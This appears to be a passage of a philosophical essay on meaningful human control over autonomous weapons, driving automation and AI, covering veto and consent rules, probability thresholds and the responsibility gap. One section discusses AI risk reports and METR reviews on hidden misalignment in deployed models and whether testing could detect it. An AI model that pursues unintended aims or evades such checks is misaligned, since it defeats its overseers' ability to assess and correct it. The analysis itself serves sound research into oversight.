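Accountability doesn't give anyone new power over the weapon, though it may make people more careful with the powers they have. Accountability also depends on people having those powers. Roff and Moyes note that a negligent commander is legally responsible for her subordinates' crimes only if she had "effective control" over them and failed to prevent or punish what they did. This test differs slightly from Rescher's negative control, because punishment comes too late to prevent the crime. But a court that asked whether the drone operator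 could have prevented the strike would be asking much the same question as Rescher.

The moral agency enactor is the hardest to classify. If only moral agents may make decisions about life and death, a human must at least be able to refuse each attack. But suppose the software proposes one vehicle out of fifty and the human approves it. She could have spared that vehicle, but she would not have attacked it if the software hadn't proposed it. The software has made part of the decision only if choosing which vehicle to propose counts as deciding. If it does, a veto can't satisfy the requirement, and people would have to choose the targets themselves.

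### Why most proposals ask for a veto

Nearly all the definite powers in these proposals are powers to stop something. One reason is that critics of autonomous weapons mostly fear what the weapons will do, and a weapon that does nothing rarely wrongs anyone. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions likewise requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but no rule requires them to ensure that they hit military targets.

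A veto is also much easier to provide. An attack succeeds only if the sensor, the software, the radio link, the motor and the warhead all work, so a person can prevent it by disabling any one of them, without understanding the others. Many people can also have a veto at once, as A and B do at their valves. An armed force can therefore give a veto to the operator, her commander and a legal adviser without any conflict between them, but then none of the three can assure an attack.

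Whether an operator has negative control over an attack depends largely on what happens if she does nothing. Trabucco's drone treated silence as permission. If it had treated silence as refusal, the operator could have kept deliberating and the six people would have survived. She can refuse under either rule, but suppose an enemy jams the radio link. Under the drone's actual rule, she has to get a message through to prevent the attack, and jamming can stop her. If the drone has to wait for her consent, sending nothing is enough to prevent the attack, even if the link is jammed, her screen is broken or she is asleep. So if jamming counts among the possible circumstances, she has negative control over the attack when silence means "no" and only influence when it means "yes".

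Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find a partial rule of this kind in the 2012 US directive. If a weapon can't complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions, it should break off or seek further input before continuing. They call this direct control, as opposed to indirect control, which comes from well-founded trust in how a system performs. The rule helps only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. If a drone misidentified six noncombatants as enemy forces with high confidence, nothing would trigger a request for further input.

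A weapon that must wait for human consent before every engagement no longer counts as autonomous. A consent rule would therefore ban autonomous weapons, which its supporters may or may not want. In a 2025 article, Wood calls some accounts of meaningful human control "bans in disguise" for this sort of reason, and the charge is fair against a consent rule. A veto rule is milder because a weapon that proceeds unless somebody stops it still counts as autonomous. It would ban only the weapons that nobody can stop in time, though in fast combat that might be most of them.

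### When the harm comes from failing to act

A veto does not help when a machine does too little. Suppose a missile is heading for a town and an automated air-defense battery classifies it as a bird. The operator needs to make the battery fire, so a stop button is useless to her. A "fire" button would give her positive control over the launch of an interceptor, but the interceptor might miss, so she would have only influence over whether the missile hits the town. And if the battery needs her consent before it fires, her hesitation would lead to deaths, although the same rule would have saved lives in Trabucco's case.

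The strict view is much harder to satisfy for harms of omission, because people can often guarantee that a machine will stop but can seldom guarantee that a rescue will succeed. A defender could reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save her, so a veto over killing matters most. That seems plausible for a weapon on the attack, but it doesn't help much with air defense or the brakes of a car.

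Traffic law has also relied on the power to stop or override. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that drivers be able to control their vehicles. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) discusses an amendment that treats automated driving functions as compatible with this requirement if the driver can override them or switch them off. This switch works differently from a weapon's stop button, because a car traveling at 100 kilometers an hour is still moving at that speed when the driver turns off the automation. The switch protects a child in the road by giving the driver positive control over braking. In a car without pedals, the driver could not take over the braking, and switching off the automation would leave nobody driving.

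Some systems do so much that turning them off would cause serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions an organization that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A hospital, for example, might let software run its ventilators and dismiss the staff who could run them by hand. Its director can still stop the software, so on Rescher's definition she has full negative control over whether it goes on operating, even if patients would die within minutes of her stopping it. She has no such control over harm to the patients, because they may be harmed whether she stops the software or leaves it on. A veto protects people only if stopping the system is safe or somebody can take over its work.

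### Two keys, and a machine with one of them

A two-person launch rule uses negative control as a safeguard. Setting aside mechanical faults, each of the two officers with launch keys has full negative control and partial positive control, like A and B at their valves.

The two-key rule makes wrongful launches rarer but missed launches more common, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that each officer would wrongly turn the key in one false alarm out of 100, and would wrongly refuse one genuine order out of 20. If they make their mistakes independently, both turn their keys in only one false alarm out of 10,000. But at least one of them refuses a genuine order in 9.75% of cases, compared with 5% for a single officer. If either key were enough, the missile would launch in about 2% of false alarms and fail to launch on only 0.25% of genuine orders. The two-key rule makes sense if a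 wrongful launch is far worse than a missed one. For an emergency brake on a train, one would want the opposite rule, under which anybody can pull it. The two-key calculation also depends on the officers making their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if both were looking at the same faulty radar picture.

Software could take the place of one officer, so that an operator may fire only at targets the software has also classified as hostile. She keeps her veto, and the software adds a second one, which may well save some of the people she aims at. No one would say that she had lost control over whether she shoots civilians. But she can no longer assure a shot, and that could matter a great deal if the software fails to classify a tank as hostile when it is about to fire on her.

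The operator doesn't share positive control with the software as the officers share it with each other, because she can't come to an agreement with it. Partial control was valuable to A because she and B could agree to open both valves. If the operator knows precisely when the software will permit the shot, it is part of her equipment, like a valve that opens only below a certain pressure, and within those limits she controls the shot alone. If she doesn't know, the software is for practical purposes one more uncertain circumstance, and she has only influence over whether the gun fires. Either way, people don't have positive control over the shot in all the circumstances in which they might need it. A defender of *human* control should count only the powers that people hold, alone or together, and should ask separately whether it matters that a machine can block them.

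### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human control a requirement in general law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and some kinds of police work. It does not cover Trabucco's drone, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

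Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Several of its requirements concern knowledge: the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. She must also have the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

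These are mainly demands for negative control over whether the system runs and whether its output takes effect. The safe-state wording addresses the ventilator problem, at least in principle. But Article 14 does not require control over the harm itself, because the stated aim of oversight is to prevent *or minimize* risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reducing a risk is influence. Providers also have to give the overseer these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves them some room to argue that a given veto would be excessive.

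The power to reverse an output goes further than a veto. If software rejects a loan application, an official who can only switch the software off can't help the applicant, but one who can reverse the decision and has the authority to lend can assure the loan. She must know, however, that there is something to reverse. Suppose hiring software reads 1,000 applications and shows a recruiter the twenty it ranks highest. She can turn down any of the twenty, so the software can't get anyone hired against her will. But if it wrongly discards the strongest applicant, she will probably never see that person's name. Article 14 allows her to set the software aside and read all 1,000 applications herself, but then the employer would have had little reason to buy it.

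Article 14 contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. When a system matches someone's face to a record, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Where the rule applies, each verifier can prevent action against someone the system has wrongly identified, but can't do anything about a match the system missed.

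## The view that a high enough probability is control enough

Defenders of a more lenient view hold that a person has control when the result she intends is probable enough, because hardly anyone would ever have control if it required a guarantee. A skilled archer can't guarantee that her arrow will hit the target, since the wind may change or the string may snap, yet most people would say that she has control of her shots. They would say the same of a pilot landing in a crosswind or a driver on a wet road.

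Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. She may have only seconds to decide. Everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and after launch a computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre say she still has meaningful human control.

Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against minimum standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in May 2014. The committee wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be recalled. If human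 control in this sense has almost never existed in war, they argue, the definition does little to clarify what is new about autonomous weapons.

Their own definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully, and that good design, testing and training give them "effective control" over the weapon's use. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch can meet this definition, since a trained operator understands its limits and how it will behave in a given environment. The definition therefore relies largely on operators knowing what the weapon will probably do, rather than on their being able to stop it.

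But they don't think reliability alone is enough. Like Roff and Moyes, they deny that a person who presses a "fire" button on cue has meaningful control, even if the button works perfectly. So the relevant probability has to be that of a result she understands and intends.

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi took up the example of the pilot in a talk at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, Miracchi (2021) argues that meaningful human control can't require total information, infallibility or the ability to abort an attack at every point. She proposes to define it by what people are allowed to be uncertain about, and how uncertain they are allowed to be. Defensive guns such as Phalanx carry a low risk of harming people, so their users may leave more to the machine. With other weapons, one has to ask which unforeseen events during an attack are likely enough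 that a human must be able to intervene.

She would also ask which errors a weapon is biased towards, and she compares the problem to racism in face recognition software. This is a useful addition because an overall error rate can hide differences between groups. A weapon that misidentifies 2% of civilians might make no mistakes about 90% of them but misidentify 20% of the rest, perhaps because they wear clothes its designers had never seen.

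### What a defender of the strict view can reply

The simplest reply is that the archer and the pilot, like the gunner whose shells scatter, control whether they shoot but only influence what they hit. If so, Horowitz and Scharre's examples show that people have long accepted weapons whose effects they only influence, but not that such influence counts as control.

Horowitz and Scharre could give up the word "control" and still ask why a drone should have to meet a standard that no catapult ever met. Miracchi's talk contains one possible answer, though she doesn't endorse it. The pilot decides to attack *that aircraft* (a *de re* decision), while a commander who launches an autonomous weapon decides to attack *whatever fits this description* (a *de dicto* decision) and doesn't know which particular things it will hit. Better sensors can raise the probability that everything the weapon hits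 fits the description, even to 100%, but that wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to autonomous weapons for this reason, because the commander still wouldn't have chosen any particular target.

Another reply is that "definitely" always meant "definitely, as long as the equipment works", so A has control at her valve even though the pipe could burst. Defenders of the lenient view will ask why we may ignore the possibility of a burst pipe. If the reason is that pipes seldom burst, the strict view also relies on a probability threshold, but applies it earlier, when deciding which circumstances count.

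This seems largely right, but the two views still treat some cases differently. Suppose one stop button fails only when its cable has come loose, which happens on one day in 1,000, and another fails at random once in 1,000 presses. The two buttons are equally reliable, but an operator can check the cable in the morning and then rely on the first button for the day, while no inspection would help her with the second.

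### Shepherd's degrees of control

Joshua Shepherd has worked out most carefully how the probability of success relates to control. In *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013), he takes a person's degree of control over carrying out an intention to be her success rate across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which she tries to carry it out.

The circumstances have to include ones that never occur. Suppose Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits the first home run of his life. He did what he intended, but he would have missed in nearly all slightly different circumstances, such as if the ball had come in a mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired. He therefore had very little control over hitting a home run. The same test works for a stop button that nobody has ever pressed, because one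 can ask how often it would stop the machine if someone pressed it.

Success also depends on how close the result must be to the goal. Shepherd's dart player, Bill, aims at the bullseye in 100 sets of circumstances. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control over hitting the bullseye is therefore 0.11, and his control over getting within five inches is 0.82. Shepherd thinks talk of somebody's *total* control doesn't refer to anything precise.

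The choice of circumstances matters just as much. Shepherd counts a set of circumstances as well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of control, and many different sets can meet that standard. A set might vary only the person's own state, or it might vary the surroundings as well. An amateur who is good at darts in his own pub may do badly in an unfamiliar one. A set can also include or leave out fears and desires that interfere. Shepherd's basketball player Nic makes 91% of his free throws in general, but he has missed the last three, and he misses again when the game depends on it.

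An armed force reporting how often its drone operators cancel wrongful strikes would have the same choices. Suppose they cancel 95% in a quiet training room with familiar terrain, and 70% at the end of a night shift with a bad radio link. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer would presumably advertise the 95%, so a critic should ask about the conditions before the number.

Shepherd adds that differences due to chance don't change how much control a person exercises. If a 50% free-throw shooter makes one shot and misses the next, and the two shots differ only by random noise, he exercised the same control both times. Likewise, if one drone operator's cancellation arrives just in time and another's arrives just too late because of a random network delay, the two operators exercised the same degree of control. This fits the common feeling that the second operator is no more to blame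 than the first, although six people died in her case and none in the other.

Rescher would object to calling all of this control. In his vitamin pill example, with the figures used earlier, a person stays free of colds in 50 winters out of 100 without the pills and in 60 with them. Shepherd counts only successes that the person's own causal powers produce, so roughly ten of the 60 would count. The person's degree of control would then be about 0.1, whereas for Rescher it would be zero.

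In *Control*, an undated poster, the philosopher Stephen Kearns proposes a simpler definition. He says an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if her favorable attitudes towards it cause it in the normal way and make it probable to degree N. For example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes him to cross it and makes his crossing probable. By this definition, the person taking the pills would apparently have control to degree 0.6 in any winter when they did keep her well, even though she had a 50% chance of staying well without them. To judge a safety device, one should therefore compare how probable a good result is with it and without it.

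### Where the threshold lies, and who sets it

Neither Shepherd's account nor Kearns's specifies how much control is enough. Chin and colleagues offer a definition that seems to include a threshold. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". It is physically possible to win a lottery without cheating, but nobody can do it reliably, so a person can't control it. They also say that success by random chance alone doesn't count as control.

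The word "reliably" replaces Rescher's "definitely", and their two illustrations relax it in different ways. The goal of arriving at a destination "bar extraordinary circumstances" accepts failure only for unusual reasons. This is close to Rescher's "definitely" with an assumption attached, much like A's control of the flow as long as the pipe is sound. The other illustration, equipment that has to work 95% of the time, accepts a certain frequency of failure, whatever the cause. This is far from "definitely", because such equipment is out of order for about 18 days a year, and a person who needs it on one of those days can't use it.

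Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "reliably" to whoever sets the goal and to the context. This seems sensible for a person running her own life, but it works less well when one party sets the goal and another bears the risk. Suppose a drone operator cancels seven in ten wrongful strikes. She fails if her commander sets the goal of cancelling all of them, but if the commander lowers the goal to half of them over a year, she reliably achieves it, even though the drone and her abilities haven't changed.

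Miracchi expects societies to disagree about which uncertainties are permissible. She argues that they can still share the aim of eliminating impermissible uncertainty and work towards standards acceptable to all, without everyone having to adopt Western values. Military incentives may be a greater difficulty than this disagreement. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an armed force's tolerance for risk can depend on its strategic position, and that seeking an advantage may push it to build weapons that humans control less. A force that sets its own threshold will be tempted to set it at whatever its newest weapon can achieve, without consulting the people in the vehicle, who would choose a higher one.

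### One stop and a thousand

Even people who agree on a number may disagree on what it applies to. Take a stop mechanism that works 99.9% of the time, and suppose that each use is independent of the others. The probability that it works every time in n uses is 0.999ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Number of uses | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
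| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An operator who will use the stop once in her career may reasonably treat it as certain if it fails 0.1% of the time, but an armed force with 1,000 such operators should expect one failure on average, and is more likely than not to see at least one. For a 99.9% chance of no failures in 1,000 uses, each stop could fail only about once in a million uses. Adding a second, independent stop with the same failure rate would achieve this, since both would fail together in 0.1% of 0.1% of cases.

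The larger number also has an advantage for the force. It has about a 98% chance of seeing no more than three failures, so it can plan for three with some confidence. It has very good control, in the lenient sense, over whether there are more than three failures, but poor control over whether there are any. Which matters more depends on what a failure does. Three stalled delivery robots are a nuisance, but one can't plan to accept three strikes on buses full of people.

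It is also a large assumption that the stops fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 rely on the same satellite link, which is down 0.1% of the time, and the force needs to use them all at once. The average number of failures is still one, but now there is a 99.9% chance that none fail and a 0.1% chance that they all do. If we compared fleets only by the probability of at least one failure, we would prefer this fleet to the one with independent stops. That seems badly wrong if a thousand simultaneous failures could start a war. Horowitz and Scharre similarly worry that a single fault could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets.

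The calculation also bears on whether control above a threshold differs in kind from influence. If a person can definitely prevent each of 1,000 attacks, and has time to deal with each, then she can definitely prevent all of them. The same isn't true of high probabilities. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% certain to lose, yet one of them is certain to win. So if 99.9% counts as control, a person can have control over each attack but not over whether all of them are prevented. This can't happen with control in Rescher's sense, but it can with any threshold below 100%.

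The objection also applies to Winning's threshold reading of Rescher. A threshold can still be useful. People mature gradually, but a voting age of eighteen settles who may vote. Similarly, a regulator might let an operator rely on a stop without a backup above a certain success rate. But the difference in kind would then be in what people are allowed to do, not in the operator's power.

Some philosophers of action look for a deeper difference in the idea that control rules out accident. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) examines this idea. Frankie's home run was an accident, but when a stop with a 99.9% chance of working succeeds, its success is not an accident. One could say that control begins where success stops being luck, but it is hard to say where that is. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a page, hoping to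 make ten legible carbon copies but not confident that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making them, he is making them intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022) report the reply that his success would be too lucky to be intentional. Both sides know the same facts about the case, so more exact odds would probably not settle the disagreement.

This line would differ from Rescher's. The heavily biased roulette wheel does not land on 17 by accident, yet for Rescher the house only influences the number.

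### Influence over somebody else's choice

In the cases so far, the remaining uncertainty came from equipment or chance, but it often comes from another agent's choices. In *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*, Sartor and Lorini (2021) try to define formally when influence amounts to control. They use STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which an agent sees to it that something happens if her choice guarantees it, whatever the other agents choose. This is very nearly positive control as defined earlier.

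On its own, this definition would make it almost impossible to control the actions of others, since they could always choose differently. The solution is to consider how one agent's choice affects what another has reason to do. Suppose a commander threatens to have an operator imprisoned if she refuses to approve a strike. She can still refuse. But if she is rational and wants above all to stay out of prison, she will approve, and the commander knows this. His threat guarantees her approval whenever she acts rationally on that wish.

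"Influence" here means something different from what Rescher meant. The commander has assured approval, assuming the operator is rational, rather than just made it more likely. In the same way, A can assure a dry pipe, assuming her valve is sound. Sartor and Lorini then work out when such influence gives an agent control over whether good or bad values are put into practice, and they intend the analysis to cover artificial agents as well as people. For a machine, the assumption would be that it pursues the goals its users think it has, which is much harder to check than a person's wish to avoid prison.

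Their work also weakens the argument for the strict view that responsibility is easier to assign when somebody could definitely have prevented the harm. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) define a form of responsibility that depends on one agent's causing another to commit a violation, which they see as the core of what lawyers call secondary or accomplice liability. Suppose that only 95% of operators would give in to the commander's threat. He then lacks control in Rescher's sense, but if his operator gives in and approves an unlawful strike, he can hardly excuse himself by saying that she might have refused. A person can therefore be responsible for what they brought about through someone else's choice, even if they couldn't have been sure of it beforehand.

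It is less clear how far this carries over to Trabucco's drone. An accomplice normally helps a wrongdoer, and a drone isn't guilty of anything. Lorini and Sartor's definition may still apply, since a machine can violate a rule without being guilty. But it would apply to the planner who authorized strikes in remote areas, or to the developers, because their choices caused the drone to attack. The operator failed to stop the attack but didn't cause it, so influence over another agent's choice is the wrong thing to look for in her case.

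### Judging a risk low and ruling it out

A defender of the lenient view also has to explain how anyone can know that the probability is high enough. To be 95% confident that a stop fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, a tester must try it about 3,000 times without a failure, in conditions like those of actual use. No such test is possible for rare and catastrophic failures, so people have to argue from indirect evidence.

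AI companies now publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to judge the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that such actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case from claims graded by likelihood. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but that nobody has found. Four supporting claims are weaker, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and draw on evidence such as experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own tests.

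Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. They provide much less support if they all depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, as when two officers look at the same faulty radar picture.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

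The two judgments are compatible. Suppose that before testing, people put the chance that a model has a hidden flaw at 10%, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the flaw 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%. The model probably does not have the flaw in either case, but the tests give much reason to think so only in the first.

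METR does not draw on Rescher, and its distinction isn't quite his. Ruling out a danger depends on what one knows, while precluding it depends on what one can do. One can rule out that the sun will fail to rise without having any power over it. But both distinctions involve the same choice between a strict and a lenient standard, since a low probability of harm satisfies only the lenient one.

Setting a threshold in advance doesn't end the argument either. In November, METR reviewed the same report's section on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

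Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk of misalignment was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented harm. This is the most awkward detail for the lenient view. A person in a room with a toothless dog is very unlikely to be seriously bitten, but that isn't because she controls the dog. So a high probability of a good outcome can't be enough for control unless somebody's actions make it high. People do have some control over which models they build and use. But if they build more capable ones, they can no longer count on limited capabilities to keep the risk low, and will have to rely more on the safeguards that METR doubted.

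## The view that limits set before deployment give control

People can make some outcomes unlikely or impossible by restricting a machine before they switch it on. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, whether or not anybody is watching it. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, uses cases like this to argue that a weapon nobody can recall may still be under meaningful human control.

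Requiring direct control over each attack would exclude such off-the-loop weapons. In his 2025 article, Wood objects that this requirement would also exclude many missile defenses, which have to act faster than people can. It might even exclude munitions that split into several warheads, since each warhead could count as a separate attack.

He thinks people can instead control a weapon by limiting what it can do. Some limits come from the hardware, since a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building. Others come from the mission, such as a search area and a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour. People also choose the target profile and the confidence level a match must reach before the weapon fires.

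Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. She can require all the sensors to agree before it fires, though on soft ground, where even a tank barely shakes the earth, she may have to switch the vibration sensor off. She can also add a camera, or upload a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack.

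Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh. The "policy loop" is where people set the weapon's rules, and the "firing loop" is the execution of those rules when the weapon fires. For Wood, meaningful control requires humans only in the policy loop. In an article for *Ethics and Armed Forces*, Wood (2024) accordingly faults critics who judge a weapon's reliability by the weapon alone. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself. A weapon that mistakes bulldozers for tanks may be acceptable in an empty desert but not beside a building site.

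In Rescher's terms, a commander who narrows the possible outcomes has negative control over the outcomes she excludes. Wood doesn't claim that she controls what remains. He says people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. Someone who fires blindly into the air controls her gun, and is using it criminally, even though she doesn't control where each bullet lands. If the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer, that doesn't show the commander lacked control, provided she understood the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it might do. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and he doesn't argue that anyone ought to deploy such weapons.

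### Extending a will and handing it over

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which she hands over her will. Suppose a combatant wants to destroy every armored vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do it. The weapon picks out the vehicles, but it attacks each one because she wanted vehicles of that kind destroyed there. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system.

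His example of a "will-offloading" system is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The software can't fire anything, but she sees its recommendation before she has formed a view, which affects how she thinks about the case. In time she may trust it more than herself. If she does, she approves every strike without really deciding on any of them. So a person in the loop may have less meaningful control than a person whose weapon can't be called back.

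Wood considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of recommendation software does the same thing as a commander who sets a target profile. He replies that the commander has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, while the officer starts from the software's answer. That is often true, but it depends on how people work. The commander might have chosen D-14 because software recommended it, and her weapon would then carry out a decision she had already handed over. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep recommendation software from having this effect.

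The comparison also leaves out the analyst's power to refuse each strike, which matters to a defender of the strict view however rarely the analyst uses it. The combatant could have kept her weapon on the ground, but after launch she can't save any particular vehicle in D-14. Wood shows that people may use a veto badly, but not that they don't need one.

### Is the software itself a form of human control?

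Tim McFarland makes a stronger claim in *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He argues that, malfunctions aside, software determines everything an autonomous weapon does, and people write the software, so autonomous control is human control whether or not anyone can intervene. In his view, the choice is between a decision that a human makes live and a decision process that humans specified earlier. An operator may still choose individual targets, or may make a broader decision, more like setting a policy, and leave the choice of individual targets to the software.

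The blog carries a disclaimer that its posts are not the organization's policy, and this post differs from that policy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) reports that in 2021 the Red Cross committee called for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

McFarland is right that the weapon has no will of its own that competes with the commander's. But writing a program doesn't give a person the power to determine its results, because programmers can write mistakes into their code without knowing it. The programmer and the commander are also different people, so the weapon may follow its instructions exactly and still do something the commander never expected.

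His account of *meaningful* control is more demanding. It requires whatever measures will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. People may rely on a weapon's autonomy only as far as they can show that it is compatible with this requirement. If "ensure" is taken literally, this is close to the strict view, except that it allows the means to be technical. McFarland suggests that people who object to autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as the dignity of those killed, should separately demand a minimum of human involvement.

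### Himmelreich on the responsibility gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone comes upon soldiers who are trying to surrender, misidentifies them and bombs them. Many people think that nobody is responsible for their deaths. Himmelreich reconstructs the argument for such a responsibility gap, which one can set out as follows:

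1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. The commander had no control, or too little, over whether the drone bombed these soldiers.
3. The drone makes decisions of a simple kind, but it isn't a moral agent and can't be responsible.
4. There are no other candidates.
5. If a human had decided to bomb the soldiers, that human would normally be responsible.

So nobody is responsible for something that somebody should answer for. Himmelreich leaves developers and politicians aside. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, but he rejects the premise about the commander.

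Himmelreich offers a sufficient condition for control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she didn't. Merely raising the outcome's probability isn't enough. The condition requires both positive and negative control, though Himmelreich doesn't cite Rescher. Like "possible circumstances" earlier, "relevantly similar" leaves open which mishaps count.

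If a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls whether it bombs the compound. If she orders a patrol, she doesn't control whether it bombs a particular target, because in a slightly different situation it would have chosen another target or none. But she does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, that the drone is in the field and bombs some target or no target, and so she controls whether people face the risk of being bombed.

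Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer can ensure that one of them dies but can't choose which one, and nobody would excuse him for that reason.

This leaves three claims that can't all be true: the commander doesn't control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the particular bombing. Some philosophers reject the first by using a weaker notion of control. Others reject the second, for instance because they think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck. Himmelreich rejects the third. He says the commander is responsible for taking the risk, and that this covers most of what people mean when they hold her responsible for the deaths. It doesn't matter that she hoped for a different result. Similarly, a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers after an injured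 climber must answer for that decision if a ranger dies, even if it was the right one.

"Some target or no target" is a strange thing to control because it is true whatever anybody does. The only substantive part is that the drone is in the field, so Himmelreich has shown that the commander controls the launch and its risk. A defender of the gap could accept this and still say that nobody controlled the bombing.

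In Rescher's terms, the commander had full negative control over this bombing because she could definitely have prevented it by not launching the drone. This doesn't meet Himmelreich's condition, which also requires that her order would have assured the bombing. But responsibility for a harm doesn't normally require that one could have guaranteed it. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist, for example, is responsible for the collision even though he could not have guaranteed it.

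Negative control of this kind is easy to have, though. A mayor who opens a bridge could have prevented every later accident on it by keeping it shut, but few people would blame her for all of them. Whether the commander is to blame depends on how large the risk was, what she knew and what she stood to gain. Himmelreich agrees that control is only part of what makes someone responsible. He claims that the control condition need not prevent the commander from being responsible, and he thinks it is easy to foresee that a weapon will sometimes choose the wrong target. Even Robert Sparrow, who made a version of the gap argument in 2007, compared a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, for which the officer who decides to fire remains responsible.

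### Ten vehicles in a valley

A roulette house can't choose the winning number, but by spinning the wheel it ensures that the ball lands in one of the pockets. Similarly, a commander can prevent strikes outside an area without choosing the target inside it. Whether she has control depends on whether the outcome is described as a strike inside the area or as a strike on a particular target.

Suppose that eight tanks and two bulldozers are standing in a valley four kilometers long and three wide. The commander launches a weapon with three warheads, each of which will hit a different vehicle. The weapon can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers, so it is equally likely to hit any of the ten. Assume for now that it works perfectly and that nothing else is in the valley.

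| Outcome | Probability if she launches | What her launch does |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits something outside the valley | 0% | precludes it |
| It hits more than three vehicles | 0% | precludes it |
| It hits at least one tank | 100% | assures it |
| It hits at least one bulldozer | 53% | leaves it to chance |
| It hits one particular tank | 30% | leaves it to chance |

The commander assures a hit on a tank because there are three warheads and only two bulldozers. The chance that both bulldozers escape is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. All five rows describe the same launch, so a supporter and a critic of the weapon can each cite a true statement about what she controls.

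If the weapon has ten warheads instead, the commander assures the destruction of every vehicle in the valley, including both bulldozers. The bulldozers' fate is no longer left to chance, but their drivers are worse off. More certainty about an outcome is an improvement only if somebody should want that outcome.

The assurances in the table also depend on several assumptions:

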